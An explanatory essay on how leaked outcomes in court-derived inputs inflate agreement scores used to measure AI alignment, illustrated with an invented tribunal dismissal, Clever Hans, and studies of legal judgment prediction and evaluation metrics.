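# Agreement with human verdicts as a measure of AI alignment, and how leaked answers inflate it

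## What an agreement score is, and how an input can give the answer away

Researchers often assess whether an AI system is aligned with people by giving it questions that people have already answered and counting how often its answers match theirs. The questions may be court cases, moral dilemmas or pairs of chatbot replies that users have ranked. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) call this agreement a common proxy for alignment and grant that it is easy to compute and to compare across systems. The method assumes that the system has to work out the answer, but sometimes the text that describes the question also gives away how people answered it. Court cases are especially prone to this, since researchers usually take the facts of a case from the judgment that decided it.

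Take an invented dispute. Ruth Adair, a supervisor at a freight depot, loses her job and brings a claim for unfair dismissal. Her complaint reads:

> I worked at the depot for six years. On 3 March I told the manager that two forklifts had faulty brakes. On 14 March he dismissed me and said it was because of an error in my timesheet. Two colleagues made the same error that week and kept their jobs. I believe he dismissed me because I reported the brakes.

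Eight months later the tribunal publishes its judgment, which has a section headed "Facts":

> The claimant supervised a shift at the respondent's depot. She said in evidence that she had reported faulty brakes on 3 March, but she had no note of the conversation and failed to establish that it took place. On 14 March, after a reasonable investigation, the respondent dismissed her for submitting an inaccurate timesheet. The manager gave a clear and consistent account of his reasons.

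To predict the result from the complaint alone, a reader has to consider whether the timing is suspicious and whether the timesheet was a pretext. The second text never states the result, but a reader can tell from it that Adair lost without forming an opinion about the dispute. "Failed to establish" settles the main disagreement over the facts, "reasonable" answers a question that the two sides had brought to the tribunal, and the last sentence shows whom the tribunal believed. The second text also leaves out the two colleagues, whom a judge who had found for Adair would probably have mentioned. A model that reads this text and names the employer as the winner will be right, but its answer is no evidence of how it would have judged the complaint.

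### The terms

The tribunal's decision that Adair's claim fails is the *verdict*. Here, the word means any human decision that researchers score a model against, including an annotator's "morally wrong" and a user's preference for one reply over another. A dataset stores the verdict as a *label* chosen from a short fixed list, which loses detail. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) sorts the outcomes of UK Employment Tribunal claims into win, loss and other, and counts both claims rejected on their substance and claims withdrawn by the claimant as losses. A verdict is also not necessarily correct. Courts make mistakes and annotators disagree, so Machidon and colleagues treat their annotators' majority label as a practical point of comparison, not as moral truth.

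An *agreement score* is any measure of how often, or how closely, a model's decisions match human verdicts. Usually it is the share of items on which the two match. When many people have judged the same item, the score can also measure how closely the model matches them on that item. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) asks the model about each moral dilemma as many times as there were human judgments, then measures the distance between the share of people who called the action acceptable and the share of the model's answers that did. If 70% of people and 90% of the model's answers accept the action, the distance is 0.2. A smaller distance means closer agreement.

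*Alignment* has many technical definitions, but in the plain sense used here, a system is aligned if it decides as the relevant people would want, for reasons they would accept. An agreement score measures whether the decisions match and gives little information about the reasons. To borrow an example from Machidon and colleagues, a person may condemn an act as a breach of trust while a model condemns it as disrespectful, and the labels will match. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, found that the quality of a model's legal reasoning gave essentially no indication of whether its prediction matched the court's decision.

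*Leakage* is information in the input that reveals the verdict and that nobody could have had before the verdict existed. Evidence often points strongly to one side, and a model can fairly use it if it was available before the verdict. For example, anyone in the hearing room could hear the depot manager's testimony, but the tribunal's finding that he was clear and consistent became available only when the tribunal decided, so a model that relies on that finding is relying on part of the decision.

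### Shortcuts, and a horse

Leakage is one source of a broader problem, shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. Some rules fit only the training examples. A shortcut also works on fresh examples from the same source, the kind most benchmarks use. But unlike a rule that keeps working on examples from elsewhere, it depends on a cue that happened to accompany the label throughout the dataset. The ordinary test cannot expose the shortcut, because the test items contain the same cue as the training items.

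The classic example is Clever Hans, a horse exhibited in the early 1900s by Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher. Hans answered questions in arithmetic, reading and music by tapping a hoof. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes showing the horse numbered cards, sometimes hiding the number from everyone else present. Hans tapped the correct number in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew it, and in 8% of 49 tests when nobody did. Large blinders had much the same effect. Hans answered correctly 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% of the time when he could not.

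The cue was a movement of the head. After asking a question, people bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, and when the taps reached the right number they gave a tiny upward jerk without knowing it. Once Pfungst understood this, he could get any answer he liked. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but kept still until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14.

Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, concludes that whoever knows the answer should not both ask the question and score the response. Using facts written by a judge breaks the part of this rule about asking the question. The judge who sets out the facts of Adair's case already knows who won, and that knowledge affects how she words them, whether or not she intends it to.

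Pfungst also recorded how a weak control misled people. Von Osten at first allowed only small blinders, and in 39 of the 108 tests with them, nobody could be sure whether Hans had seen the questioner. Hans got 72% of those 39 tests right. Von Osten counted them as tests in which Hans could not see the questioner, so Hans seemed to need no visual signal. An evaluator makes a similar mistake by deleting the sentence that announces a case's result, leaving in "failed to establish", and reporting that the score stayed high.

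Geirhos and colleagues had in mind networks that learn a cue from many labelled examples. A current language model can benefit from a leak without such training, because it can read the input. If it is given the tribunal's account of Adair's case and no other cases, it has the same clues as a human reader. So an evaluator cannot assume that a model is safe from a dataset's shortcuts just because it never trained on that dataset.

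### Printed, implied or remembered

A model can match a verdict that it did not work out in three ways, and they call for different checks.

The input may contain the answer. If the "Facts" in Adair's case ended with "The tribunal therefore dismisses the claim", a program that searches for the word "dismisses" would do as well as any model. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) contains tasks built from the court registries of five countries, some of which ask a model to name the type of court or the form of the document. A decision of France's highest ordinary court opens with the words "Cour de cassation", and a Polish judgment carries the heading "WYROK", which means judgment. Those labels are not rulings on who was right, but the text can reveal a win or loss in the same way. Watson and colleagues give "succeeds" and "struck out" as examples from employment claims.

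The wording can also imply the answer without stating it, as in the second account of Adair's dismissal. Watson and colleagues point to phrases such as "not accepted" and "failed to establish". This kind of leak is harder to find, partly because people will disagree about particular phrases. Most readers would probably call "after an investigation" neutral and "after a reasonable investigation" a leak, but many phrases fall somewhere between the two. When the answer is implied by an omission, such as that of the two colleagues from the tribunal's text, there is no phrase to search for.

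The last way the answer can reach a model is through its training data. Courts publish their decisions and developers train language models on large amounts of public text, so a model may have already processed the judgment it is supposed to predict. If Adair's case were real and several years old, a model given her complaint could produce the outcome from its training data, even though the complaint doesn't reveal it. Watson and colleagues add that later commentary and judgments can also introduce the outcome into the training data. This problem is usually called contamination, and cleaning the input does not fix it. Ovcharov distinguishes contamination from labels printed in the document, but usage varies. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, apply both "contamination" and "leakage" to judgment texts that contain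 the verdict. Here, "leakage" always means that something in the input gives away the answer.

### Accuracy, macro-F1 and kappa

Three measures account for most published agreement scores on tasks with fixed labels. *Accuracy* is the share of items on which the model's label matches the verdict. It is simple to understand, but it is easily inflated when one label is much more common than the others. If a human rights court finds no violation in 90% of its cases, a model that always answers "no violation" agrees with the court 90% of the time without reading anything.

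*Macro-F1* deals with this by scoring each label separately. Precision is the share of the model's uses of a label that were correct, and recall is the share of items with that label that the model labeled correctly. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro-F1 is the plain average of the labels' F1 scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The model that always answers "no violation" scores 0.95 on that label and 0 on "violation", which averages to 0.47. Watson and colleagues chose macro-F1 because their labels were uneven, with 48.8% of claims labeled losses, 39.5% wins and 11.7% other. Always answering "loss" would give an accuracy of 48.8% but a macro-F1 of 0.22.

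*Cohen's kappa* asks how far agreement exceeds what the label frequencies alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is calculated by multiplying, for each label, the share of items to which people gave it by the share to which the model gave it, then adding up the products. For the model that always answers "no violation", this is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Observed agreement is also 0.9, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement below the expected level gives a negative value.

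| Behaviour on 100 cases, 10 of them violations | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no violation" | 90% | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| Answers "violation" ten times, seven of them correctly | 94% | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Copies a verdict printed in every input | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first two rows have similar accuracy but clearly different kappa. Kappa corrects for uneven labels but not for leakage. As the third row shows, a model that copies every answer gets a perfect score on all three measures, so reporting kappa doesn't protect a paper's results against leakage.

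The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion on real data. One of Ovcharov's tasks asks for the subject area of Lithuanian court decisions, and a single area covers 59% of them. Always naming that area would therefore give 59% accuracy, and five of the seven models in the main comparison scored lower. Yet the seven models' kappas ranged from 0.36 to 0.47, while always naming the same area gives a kappa of 0.00. The models had picked up something about the documents that wasn't visible from their accuracy.

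Kappa depends on which labels go into the calculation. The best model in the study by Machidon and colleagues agreed with the human majority on 88.9% of items, and the highest kappa they report is 0.857. Together, these figures imply an expected chance agreement of about 0.22. But every question in their benchmark has two possible answers, so a guesser would match roughly half the time. They probably pooled the labels of five moral tasks into one list, which makes a chance match look rarer than it is within any one task. With an expected agreement of 0.5, the same 88.9% gives a kappa of 0.78.

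It also helps to compare an agreement score with how well people agree with each other. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which examines models that grade answers in place of human graders, found an average kappa of 0.801 between pairs of humans. It counts a model as human-like if the model's own average is within one standard deviation of that figure. On such a task, a kappa of 0.8 is about as high as one could reasonably expect. The figure does not apply to other tasks, where people may agree more or less.

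### Why a leak does more damage to a claim about alignment

Whether leakage matters depends on what the score is used for. Kapoor and colleagues separate legal tools that process information from tools that predict what a court will do. Suppose a law firm wants software that lists who won in old judgments. The verdict will be in the text when the firm uses the software, just as it is during the test, so a high score shows that the software can do what the firm needs. But the same score on the same documents is very weak evidence that the software can predict verdicts. Kapoor and colleagues cite a review of 171 court-prediction papers, which found that only a small minority actually predicted court decisions.

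A claim about alignment is in the same position as the prediction tool, with more at stake. People want an agreement score so they can tell how the model will act in cases that no one has decided yet, where there is no verdict to leak. Nobody needs a model just to reproduce existing verdicts. A lookup table could do that, as Geirhos and colleagues remark about labelled datasets in general.

Suppose that 400 of 1,000 test cases leak the verdict, and a model matches 98% of those and 60% of the other 600. Its overall score is 75%. A hospital or benefits office using the model on new disputes of the same kind should expect agreement closer to 60%, which is not much better than tossing a coin if the questions are yes-or-no and evenly split. The 400 leaky cases are also useless for telling models apart. If the input says that Adair "failed to establish" her claim, a model that would otherwise side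 with the employer every time and a model that would otherwise weigh her evidence carefully will both match the tribunal.

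## Deciding what a match with a human verdict is meant to show

An evaluator has to decide what a high agreement score is meant to show before choosing what the model will read, because the right input depends on the claim being tested.

Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2023), in *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions*, divide research on predicting court decisions into three tasks. *Outcome identification* means finding the verdict in a text that contains it. *Outcome-based judgement categorisation* means sorting decided cases by outcome, using the text the court published with its decision after the statement of the result has been removed. *Outcome forecasting* means predicting a decision from material that existed before it. A claim about alignment goes further than all three because it is about how the model itself would decide, and why. The table lists the possible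 claims from weakest to strongest.

| Claim about the model | What it reads | How to test the claim |
|---|---|---|
| It can find a verdict (identification) | The full judgment | Compare its answer with an expert's reading of the same judgment |
| It can sort decided cases by outcome (categorisation) | The judgment without the stated result | Compare its labels with the outcomes of cases it has not seen |
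| It can forecast an undecided case | Only documents that exist before the decision | Compare its answers with decisions that come later |
| It decides as people would on the same evidence | Everything those people read and heard, or a shorter text that both get | Ask both who should win, and compare them case by case |
| It does so for reasons they would accept | The same | Have them assess its reasons, and check that those reasons drive its decisions |

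### Finding and sorting

Identifying the verdict in a written judgment is a worthwhile task. In *Automatic Information Extraction From Employment Tribunal Judgements Using Large Language Models* (2024), researchers asked GPT-4 to read tribunal judgments and classify the result as the claimant winning, losing, partly winning, or "other". This is harder than it sounds because, according to *The Cambridge Law Corpus* (2023), a collection of UK judgments, courts follow no convention for wording a result, and when several judges give speeches it can be difficult to tell what they decided together. But even a perfect score would not show how GPT-4 would have decided the claims.

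The distinction between categorisation and forecasting causes more trouble, because researchers call both "prediction". *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (2024), which also covers employment tribunals, gives models the facts and claims of a case without explicit information about the outcome, and uses the word "prediction" for that reason. But the facts come from judgments, so the task is still categorisation.

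A questionnaire can have the same defect as a text. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, discuss a program for fair-trial cases at the European Court of Human Rights that works through a decision tree. To use it on a new case, someone has to answer questions that only a judge can settle with authority, so the user makes part of the decision and the program completes it.

Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, think categorisation can help to identify the factors and arguments that matter to a court. Medvedeva and McBride see no use in it for anyone who wants to know a future result, and remark that a lawyer who wants to know a past result can read the judgment. These views are compatible. A historian of the tribunal might learn a good deal from a model that sorts its cases well, but Adair, who is deciding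 whether to sue, would learn nothing from it about her chances.

### Forecasting, and why it is not the same as deciding

In a test of forecasting, no part of the input may derive from the judgment the model is meant to predict. The requirement for training data is less strict. Medvedeva and McBride accept that a developer may train on published judgments as long as the test uses only material from before the judgment. Even so, their review, which Kapoor and colleagues cite, found only 12 papers out of 171 with suitable data. Those 12 reported accuracies or similar scores between 56% and 79%, while many of the others reported more than 90%.

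*A general approach for predicting the behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2017) is a well-known forecasting study. Its model used coded facts about each case that were, in principle, available before the ruling, and correctly predicted 70.2% of the US Supreme Court's decisions over almost two centuries. The court left the existing position in place in about 60% of the cases, so the model made a modest but real gain of about ten percentage points over a program that always predicted no change.

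Matching the justices' verdicts still isn't evidence that the model decides as they do, because a forecaster may use anything that helps, including things that a decent judge would ignore. Medvedeva and McBride mention a study of asylum decisions that added weather and news trends to its inputs and reached up to 79% accuracy. If judges were harsher on hot days, checking the temperature would improve a forecast, even though a good judge would disregard it. Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling (2020) predicted human rights outcomes with an average accuracy of 65% from the judges' surnames alone. (The surnames may partly reveal which country the applicant was suing, since the judge elected for that country normally sits.) In her thesis, *Identification, Categorisation and Forecasting of Court Decisions* (2022), Medvedeva argues against replacing judges with algorithms and stresses that predicting a decision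 and making one are very different processes.

A model's failure to forecast a verdict also doesn't show that it would disagree with the tribunal on the same evidence. In Adair's case, the tribunal heard the manager testify, but her complaint doesn't cover his testimony. A model that sides with her after reading the complaint might have sided with him on the full evidence. To find out, an evaluator must give the model the whole record or give people the same short text as the model.

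Watson and colleagues did the latter in their study of employment claims. They gave law PhD students who specialised in employment law the same case summaries and claim descriptions that the models received. This *matched-input human baseline* shows how much a trained person can get out of the input. But the students had to predict what the tribunal had decided, and for a claim about alignment the better question is who ought to win. The summaries also came from judgments, so a phrase that revealed the result could help the students as well as the models.

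A system's reasons need to be tested separately from its verdicts, and few evaluators do this. *A rapid evidence review of evaluation techniques for large language models* found that 23 of 24 legal prediction studies asked for a classification, typically between two verdicts, while only six tested reasoning at all. Medvedeva and McBride want explanations that rest on law, concern future judgments and pass a check for soundness, and in 2023 they knew of no system whose explanations did all three. Missing reasons matter less to a lawyer, who can supply her own analysis, than to a person without a lawyer, who can't make sense of a bare "you will lose". A litigant also cannot challenge a machine's decision without knowing its legal basis. Where every case has the same recorded features, as with German credit decisions, an evaluator can also get evidence about reasoning without written explanations,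 by comparing the weight that the humans and the system give to each feature.

### Why anyone would want court verdicts

Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, gives the fullest answer to why alignment researchers should bother with courts despite these difficulties. He starts from the problem of telling an AI system what one wants. He imagines a client who asks an automated adviser to maximise her expected wealth at retirement, and the adviser takes enormous risks. She then asks it to maximise the chance of a comfortable minimum, and it builds up holdings that are worth a fortune on paper but that she can't sell without crashing their price. Each instruction has a gap, and she can't list all the gaps in advance.

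Lawyers have the same problem with contracts and deal with it partly through standards such as "reasonable" or "in good faith". The client could tell the adviser to act as her *fiduciary*, someone with a legal duty to serve another person's interests, as trustees and company directors have. The word is vague, but courts have spent a long time working out what it requires of different people in different situations. Nay expects a model to apply a standard to new situations better than it would a list of rules. Rules are also less precise than they look. He cites an experiment in which 52 programmers each automated ordinary speed limits, and their programs issued markedly different numbers of tickets for the same driving.

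Verdicts are also plentiful. In five years, US courts issued more than 18,000 opinions (documents that give a court's decision and its reasons) that mentioned a breach of fiduciary duty. Judges are also accountable, unlike the paid raters who usually supply feedback for AI training, because they have to justify their decisions and a higher court can correct them. Nay considers democratic law imperfect but the best existing way to capture the values of many people at once. He adds that courts already rule on the conduct of experts whose work judges don't fully understand, which people will need to do with very capable AI.

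Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, sees a deeper resemblance between judges and language models. A judge looks for the pattern in earlier decisions and extends it to a new dispute, much as a language model extends patterns from its training data to a new prompt. In both cases, the earlier material may permit more than one answer. The judge then has to choose based on something like justice or policy, and alignment researchers try to give models principles for making such choices. The judge's reasons then guide those who face the next case.

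This is a strong argument for having models learn from court decisions, but a weaker one for scoring models by their agreement with courts. A court opinion is good teaching material because it explains how the facts led to the result. That also makes it a bad source of test questions, since it is hard to extract the facts without including some of the explanation.

### What Nay's 78% supports

Nay's own experiment ran into this problem. From the 18,000 opinions, dated January 2018 to December 2022, he kept the 1,000 that discussed fiduciary duty most extensively. OpenAI's model text-davinci-003 then went through each opinion from beginning to end and rewrote it as a series of steps. Each step had a *state* (the situation), an *action* (what the alleged fiduciary or a related person did) and a *legal reward* (whether the court viewed the action as positive or negative, or was unsure). The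 model next reviewed its own output, and Nay dropped the opinions whose steps it didn't confidently identify as describing real fiduciary obligations. Just over 500 opinions remained, with a median of seven steps each.

Nay tested each model by showing it the state and the action and asking for the legal reward. He scored only steps with a positive or negative reward. The two were about equally common, so always giving the same answer would have been right about half the time. Curie, a small OpenAI model from 2020, scored 27%, text-davinci-002 scored 73%, and text-davinci-003, released in November 2022, scored 78%.

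The same model extracted the situation, the action and the label from the same court opinion. Nay instructed it to leave out material unrelated to the facts, such as discussion of other cases, and he withheld the text of the reward during the test. He describes no other measure to keep the court's evaluation out of the descriptions of the situation and the action, and no check on whether they included any of it.

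The sample he prints suggests that some of it may have. It concerns a lawsuit over a retirement plan at M&T Bank. In one step, the state is that the plaintiffs accuse the fiduciaries of failing to monitor the plan's investments, the action is that the bank "failed to monitor the Plan's investments", and the reward is negative. Another step describes the funds the bank added as "expensive, poor-performing", and its reward is also negative. A reader could get both rewards right without understanding fiduciary duty.

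The action presents the failure as a fact, with no "allegedly", and text-davinci-003 wrote that sentence from an opinion that also contained the court's view. A reader can't tell whether the court had found a failure or the plaintiffs had alleged one and the model dropped the qualifier. If it was the plaintiffs' allegation, it existed before the ruling and a forecaster could use it.

Leaked answers could raise the score a lot. If the wording gave away the answer in 56% of the steps and a model guessed on the rest, it would be right on 56% plus half of the remaining 44%, or 78%. The real share is unknown, and text-davinci-003 may well have done some legal reasoning, but we can't tell from the score how much of its accuracy came from reasoning and how much from the wording.

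Another problem is that the labels record text-davinci-003's reading of what each court thought, and paralegals were still checking them when Nay published. Because text-davinci-003 also took the test, its 78% score partly measures agreement with itself, which could explain some of its five-point lead over text-davinci-002. Watson and colleagues also used a language model to prepare their inputs, but a human expert labelled all 1,128 claims in their test set from the full judgments.

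The jump from 27% is just as hard to interpret. Curie scored below the 33% expected from picking at random among positive, negative and unsure. It also failed to give a confidence rating when asked for one, so its low score was probably due more to trouble following the instructions than to trouble with the law.

The 78% is therefore evidence that, given descriptions drawn from decided cases, text-davinci-003 could usually tell which actions the court had viewed badly, at least according to the same model's reading of the opinions. It isn't evidence that the model could forecast a court's view, let alone decide as a court would. To test forecasting, Nay would have had to take the situations and actions from complaints, replies and evidence, and only the labels from the opinions. He called the results provisional and a first step. The three models are now obsolete, but building a test this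 way is easier today than it was in 2023.

### When the verdict is a poor target

Even if no answers leak into the input, whether a model should match every human verdict depends on whether those verdicts are correct. Suppose a tribunal gets 10 of 100 cases wrong because it gives too much credit to managers' testimony. A model that shares this bias agrees with the tribunal 100% of the time, so it looks better than a model that decides every case correctly and agrees only 90% of the time.

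A model that departs from a human verdict has often made no clear error, because competent people disagree. *Individual Differences in Judicial Behavior* cites a 1980 study in which lawyers considered four simple private-law cases and split almost equally on each. A model that matches the court in such a case agrees with about half of the profession and disagrees with the rest. Caputo's account of precedent supports the same conclusion, since a verdict may be only one of several results that the earlier cases allowed.

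Verdicts can also become outdated. Higher courts overturn some decisions on appeal, so a dataset of first-instance rulings may well include some that have since been reversed. In *Using deep learning to predict outcomes of legal appeals*, de Menezes-Neto and Clementino (2022) tried to forecast how Brazilian federal courts would rule on appeals. The law can also change. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the US Supreme Court overruled its long-standing decisions on abortion, so verdicts that had correctly applied the old rule were no longer a guide to how a court would decide. Medvedeva and McBride worry that law could instead stagnate if judges aligned their decisions with systems that had learned only from past ones.

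A court sometimes decides a case without ruling on the question an evaluator has in mind. If Adair had missed the deadline for her claim, the tribunal could have rejected it without considering whether the depot had treated her badly. An evaluator who used that verdict would count a model that says the depot did treat her badly as disagreeing with the tribunal, even though the tribunal never took a view. Such cases are common at the European Court of Human Rights. Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues report that in 2020 it dismissed 37,289 applications on admissibility grounds, often for reasons such as a missed time limit, while its chambers decided cases covering 1,901 applications. Of the inadmissible cases, they kept only those the court had rejected on their merits and counted them as "no violation".

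## Choosing inputs that existed before the decision

Evaluators take their inputs from judgments because one document, often free to download, supplies both an account of the facts and the verdict to score against. A test of whether a model can forecast or decide cases needs another source for the facts.

### How the outcome gets into the facts

A case starts with two accounts, here Adair's complaint and the depot's reply. Each side then revises its story to answer the other's, and witnesses may say something different at the hearing from what they wrote beforehand. Where the accounts conflict, the tribunal has to choose, and it doesn't accept that Adair reported the brakes.

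That choice affects which other facts matter. Medvedeva and McBride explain that courts consider only facts that bear on the legal rules they think are relevant. If Adair never reported the brakes, the depot can't have dismissed her for reporting them. The condition of the forklifts no longer matters, and the two colleagues who made the same timesheet error matter much less, which may be why the judgment leaves them out.

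Niklaus, Chalkidis and Stürmer (2021) note in *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* that the Swiss Federal Supreme Court drafts the facts of a case together with the legal reasoning, and often words the facts to support it. They still gave their models the facts, partly because they considered them less biased than the reasoning. Court clerks told them that the reasoning takes about 85% of the drafting time and the facts only 10% (in criminal cases, 50% and 45%). Removing the reasoning therefore removes the part that takes the most time to draft, but the people who wrote the facts still knew how the case would end.

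A language model that summarises a judgment can pass all of this on. Even when told to extract only the facts, it has only the judge's version to work from, and it may treat "after a reasonable investigation" as a fact. It may also copy the result itself. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about human judgments of creative work, but an appendix describes how the researchers built a collection of US legal cases. Their first attempt put verdicts, awards and back pay into the field meant for facts. In each group of cases, 17% to 22% of the court opinions were also written after the result and dealt with matters such as legal fees, so a summary could hardly avoid revealing who had won. The researchers rewrote the extraction instructions over six rounds and had a separate model try to name the winner from the facts, until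 it found no more genuine leaks.

The summarising model can create a leak that wasn't in the original opinion, so searching the opinions for leaked phrases won't find it. Spangher and colleagues read 20 extracted accounts from one group of cases and found that the model had made up five of them. The source documents were forms that sent a case back by agreement and contained no facts, so the model had supplied a stock story. Four of the five cases had the same label, so the stock story gave away the answer. The researchers then removed 2,639 of the 52,841 cases because they came from such forms or from very short documents, and 94% of the removed cases had that label.

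### What better inputs do to the score

The 12 studies with suitable data scored between 56% and 79%, while other studies reported 99% for French courts and 98% for the European Court of Human Rights. Niklaus and colleagues suspect that the French study leaked the label, because it used the entire description of each case rather than only the facts. But the two groups also differ in their courts, labels and measures, and only seven of the 12 studies worked from text, so an evaluator can't use this comparison to measure how much a particular input inflates a score.

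Medvedeva and colleagues came closer to measuring that by running the same models on the same human rights cases with two different inputs. One was the "communicated case", a document the European Court of Human Rights may send to the government concerned when it decides to examine an application. It contains a summary of the applicant's account and questions about the alleged violation. The court publishes one for about 15–20% of applications, often years before it rules. The other input was the facts taken from the court's eventual decision. The researchers labelled a case a violation if the court had found at least one. They trained each model on cases decided before a given year and tested it on cases decided in that year.

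Medvedeva and McBride quote the most striking result, in which H-BERT, a version of the language model BERT adapted to long documents, reached a macro-F1 of 0.92 on facts from 2019 decisions but 0.64 on the communicated cases. The table compares this result with those for the other years and for a support vector machine (SVM), a simpler model that relies on short sequences of words.

| Year of decision | H-BERT, facts from the decision | H-BERT, communicated case | SVM, facts from the decision | SVM, communicated case |
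|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 2017 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| 2018 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| 2019 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| 2020 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

H-BERT's largest gap in the five years was 0.28, in 2019. The researchers also tested a third model, LEGAL-BERT, and the median gap across all 15 comparisons is 0.16. The gap disappeared in 2020 because the scores on facts from decisions fell sharply. H-BERT labelled 62% of that year's violations "no violation". The researchers checked the length and vocabulary of the cases, the mix of countries and the court's policies, but found no explanation. A gap of about 0.16, with one unexplained exception, is a fairer summary of the study than H-BERT's 2019 scores of 0.92 and 0.64.

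Even the smaller figure overstates the effect of leakage, because replacing the later text with the earlier one removes both the court's conclusions and information that a model could fairly use. A communicated case gives only the applicant's side, while the facts in the final decision also cover the government's side and whatever the court learned from its investigation. Much of that information existed before the ruling.

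Some of the results suggest that leaving out the other side's account matters. On communicated cases, the models recognised violations better than non-violations, as one would expect when the input comes only from people alleging a violation. The difference was generally much smaller on facts from 2018 and 2019 decisions.

Other results point to leakage. The facts in the decisions averaged about 2,000 words and the communicated cases about 1,800, so the researchers cut the longer texts to match. The SVM still scored 0.83 for 2019 and 0.77 for 2018, and they concluded that the ruling affects how the court formulates the facts. The test rules out length as the cause, but the shortened texts still contained the government's side.

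LEGAL-BERT's result is harder to explain without a leak. The model reads at most 512 tokens (words or parts of words), roughly the first fifth of the facts in an average decision. According to the researchers, the opening facts are mostly about procedure and the applicant. The government's defence can therefore hardly explain the model's score of 0.90 for 2019. The type of document might explain it, because some "no violation" cases were decisions on admissibility, which differ in form from full judgments. A model could have learned to tell the two apart. It couldn't do this with communicated cases, which all have the same form.

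A third input would help separate the two causes. An evaluator could give the model the applicant's summary together with the government's written reply, both from before the ruling. Suppose the model scored 0.74 with both documents, compared with 0.64 with the summary alone and 0.92 with the facts from the decision. The government's reply would then account for 0.10 of the 0.28 gap. Leakage could account for at most the remaining 0.18, because the court may also have relied on evidence that neither document mentions.

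### How much the tone gives away

Spangher and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of wording. After cleaning their extracted facts, they tested how well tone and framing alone separated cases that plaintiffs had won from cases they had lost. They report the result as an AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

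In three groups of US district court cases, tone alone scored 0.627, 0.603 and 0.551, while models that used the whole account scored about 0.72 to 0.78. The researchers also give figures for two of the groups by the stage at which the court ruled.

| Stage of the ruling | Origin of the facts | AUC from tone alone |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | The judge's findings, written after the decision | 0.718 and 0.656 |
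| Summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) | The written evidence on file | 0.601 and 0.527 |
| Motion to dismiss (an early request to throw the case out) | The plaintiff's complaint | 0.573 and 0.538 |

Tone therefore gave away much more when a judge had made findings than when the facts came from a plaintiff. But even the text in the bottom row came from a judge's opinion. At that stage a US judge generally has to assume the plaintiff's allegations are true and repeats them without deciding between the parties. Nobody compared a judgment with the complaint as Adair would have filed it. Cases that reach trial also differ from cases that end early, which may explain part of the difference.

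Leakage may be greater than the trial figures show, because tone is only one way a result can get into the facts. A judge could write in neutral language that Adair never reported the brakes. But tone isn't always a leak. A lawyer with a strong case may write a more confident complaint, and a model can fairly take that into account.

An evaluator who can get only judgments is better off using rulings on early motions than rulings after trial. Watson and colleagues found that their tribunal summaries still contained useful signal after they removed the leaked phrases, but forecasting requires documents that existed before the decision.

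### What a model could read instead

Each of the alternatives leaves something out.

| Input | What it contains | What it omits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | One side's allegations and demands | The other side's answer and most of the evidence | Court fees or a visit to the archive in many places |
| Briefs from both sides | Competing arguments about facts and law | Live testimony, and anything neither side wanted to raise | Few courts publish them |
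| Lower-court ruling | Findings, reasons and a result | Anything new on appeal | Little where courts publish at every level, but it contains another judge's verdict |
| Evidence list | What each side submitted and what it is meant to prove | Most of the detail, and how witnesses came across | Hard to get except from the judgment |
| File of a pending case | Everything submitted so far | Whatever comes later | Months or years of waiting |

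Medvedeva and McBride collect results for several of these documents. Studies using complaints and plaintiffs' claims reported accuracies of 61% and 67%. One that used legal briefs reported a Matthews correlation of 0.48, on a scale where guessing gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1. Among studies that used lower-court rulings, one of German tax appeals reported an F1 of 0.57, and the Brazilian study of appeals reported a Matthews correlation of 0.37. The courts and measures differ too much to show which document is best, but the results do show that nobody should expect 90% accuracy.

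A complaint gives only one side, so testing a model on complaints is better evidence that it can forecast outcomes than that it can decide cases. Briefs from both sides at least give the model a dispute to decide. The US Supreme Court publishes most of the parties' filings, so it is a practical place to start.

A lower-court ruling exists before the appeal is decided, but the judge's account of the facts favours whoever won the first time. If the higher court usually leaves rulings in place, a model can score well by identifying who won in the lower court and predicting the same winner. In the Swiss dataset, more than three-quarters of the appeals failed. An evaluator who uses lower-court rulings should report how often the higher court disagreed and score those cases separately.

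Evidence lists seem to be good inputs because they show what both sides had before anyone weighed it. *Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) presents a test built from 657 Chinese civil cases. In one case, about a restaurant's unpaid rent, the tenant submitted a closure application and a chat record to show that it had left by 31 May, while the landlord submitted documents to show that it was still there on 7 July. A model that reads the evidence has to choose between these dates itself, whereas the court's findings would give it the answer.

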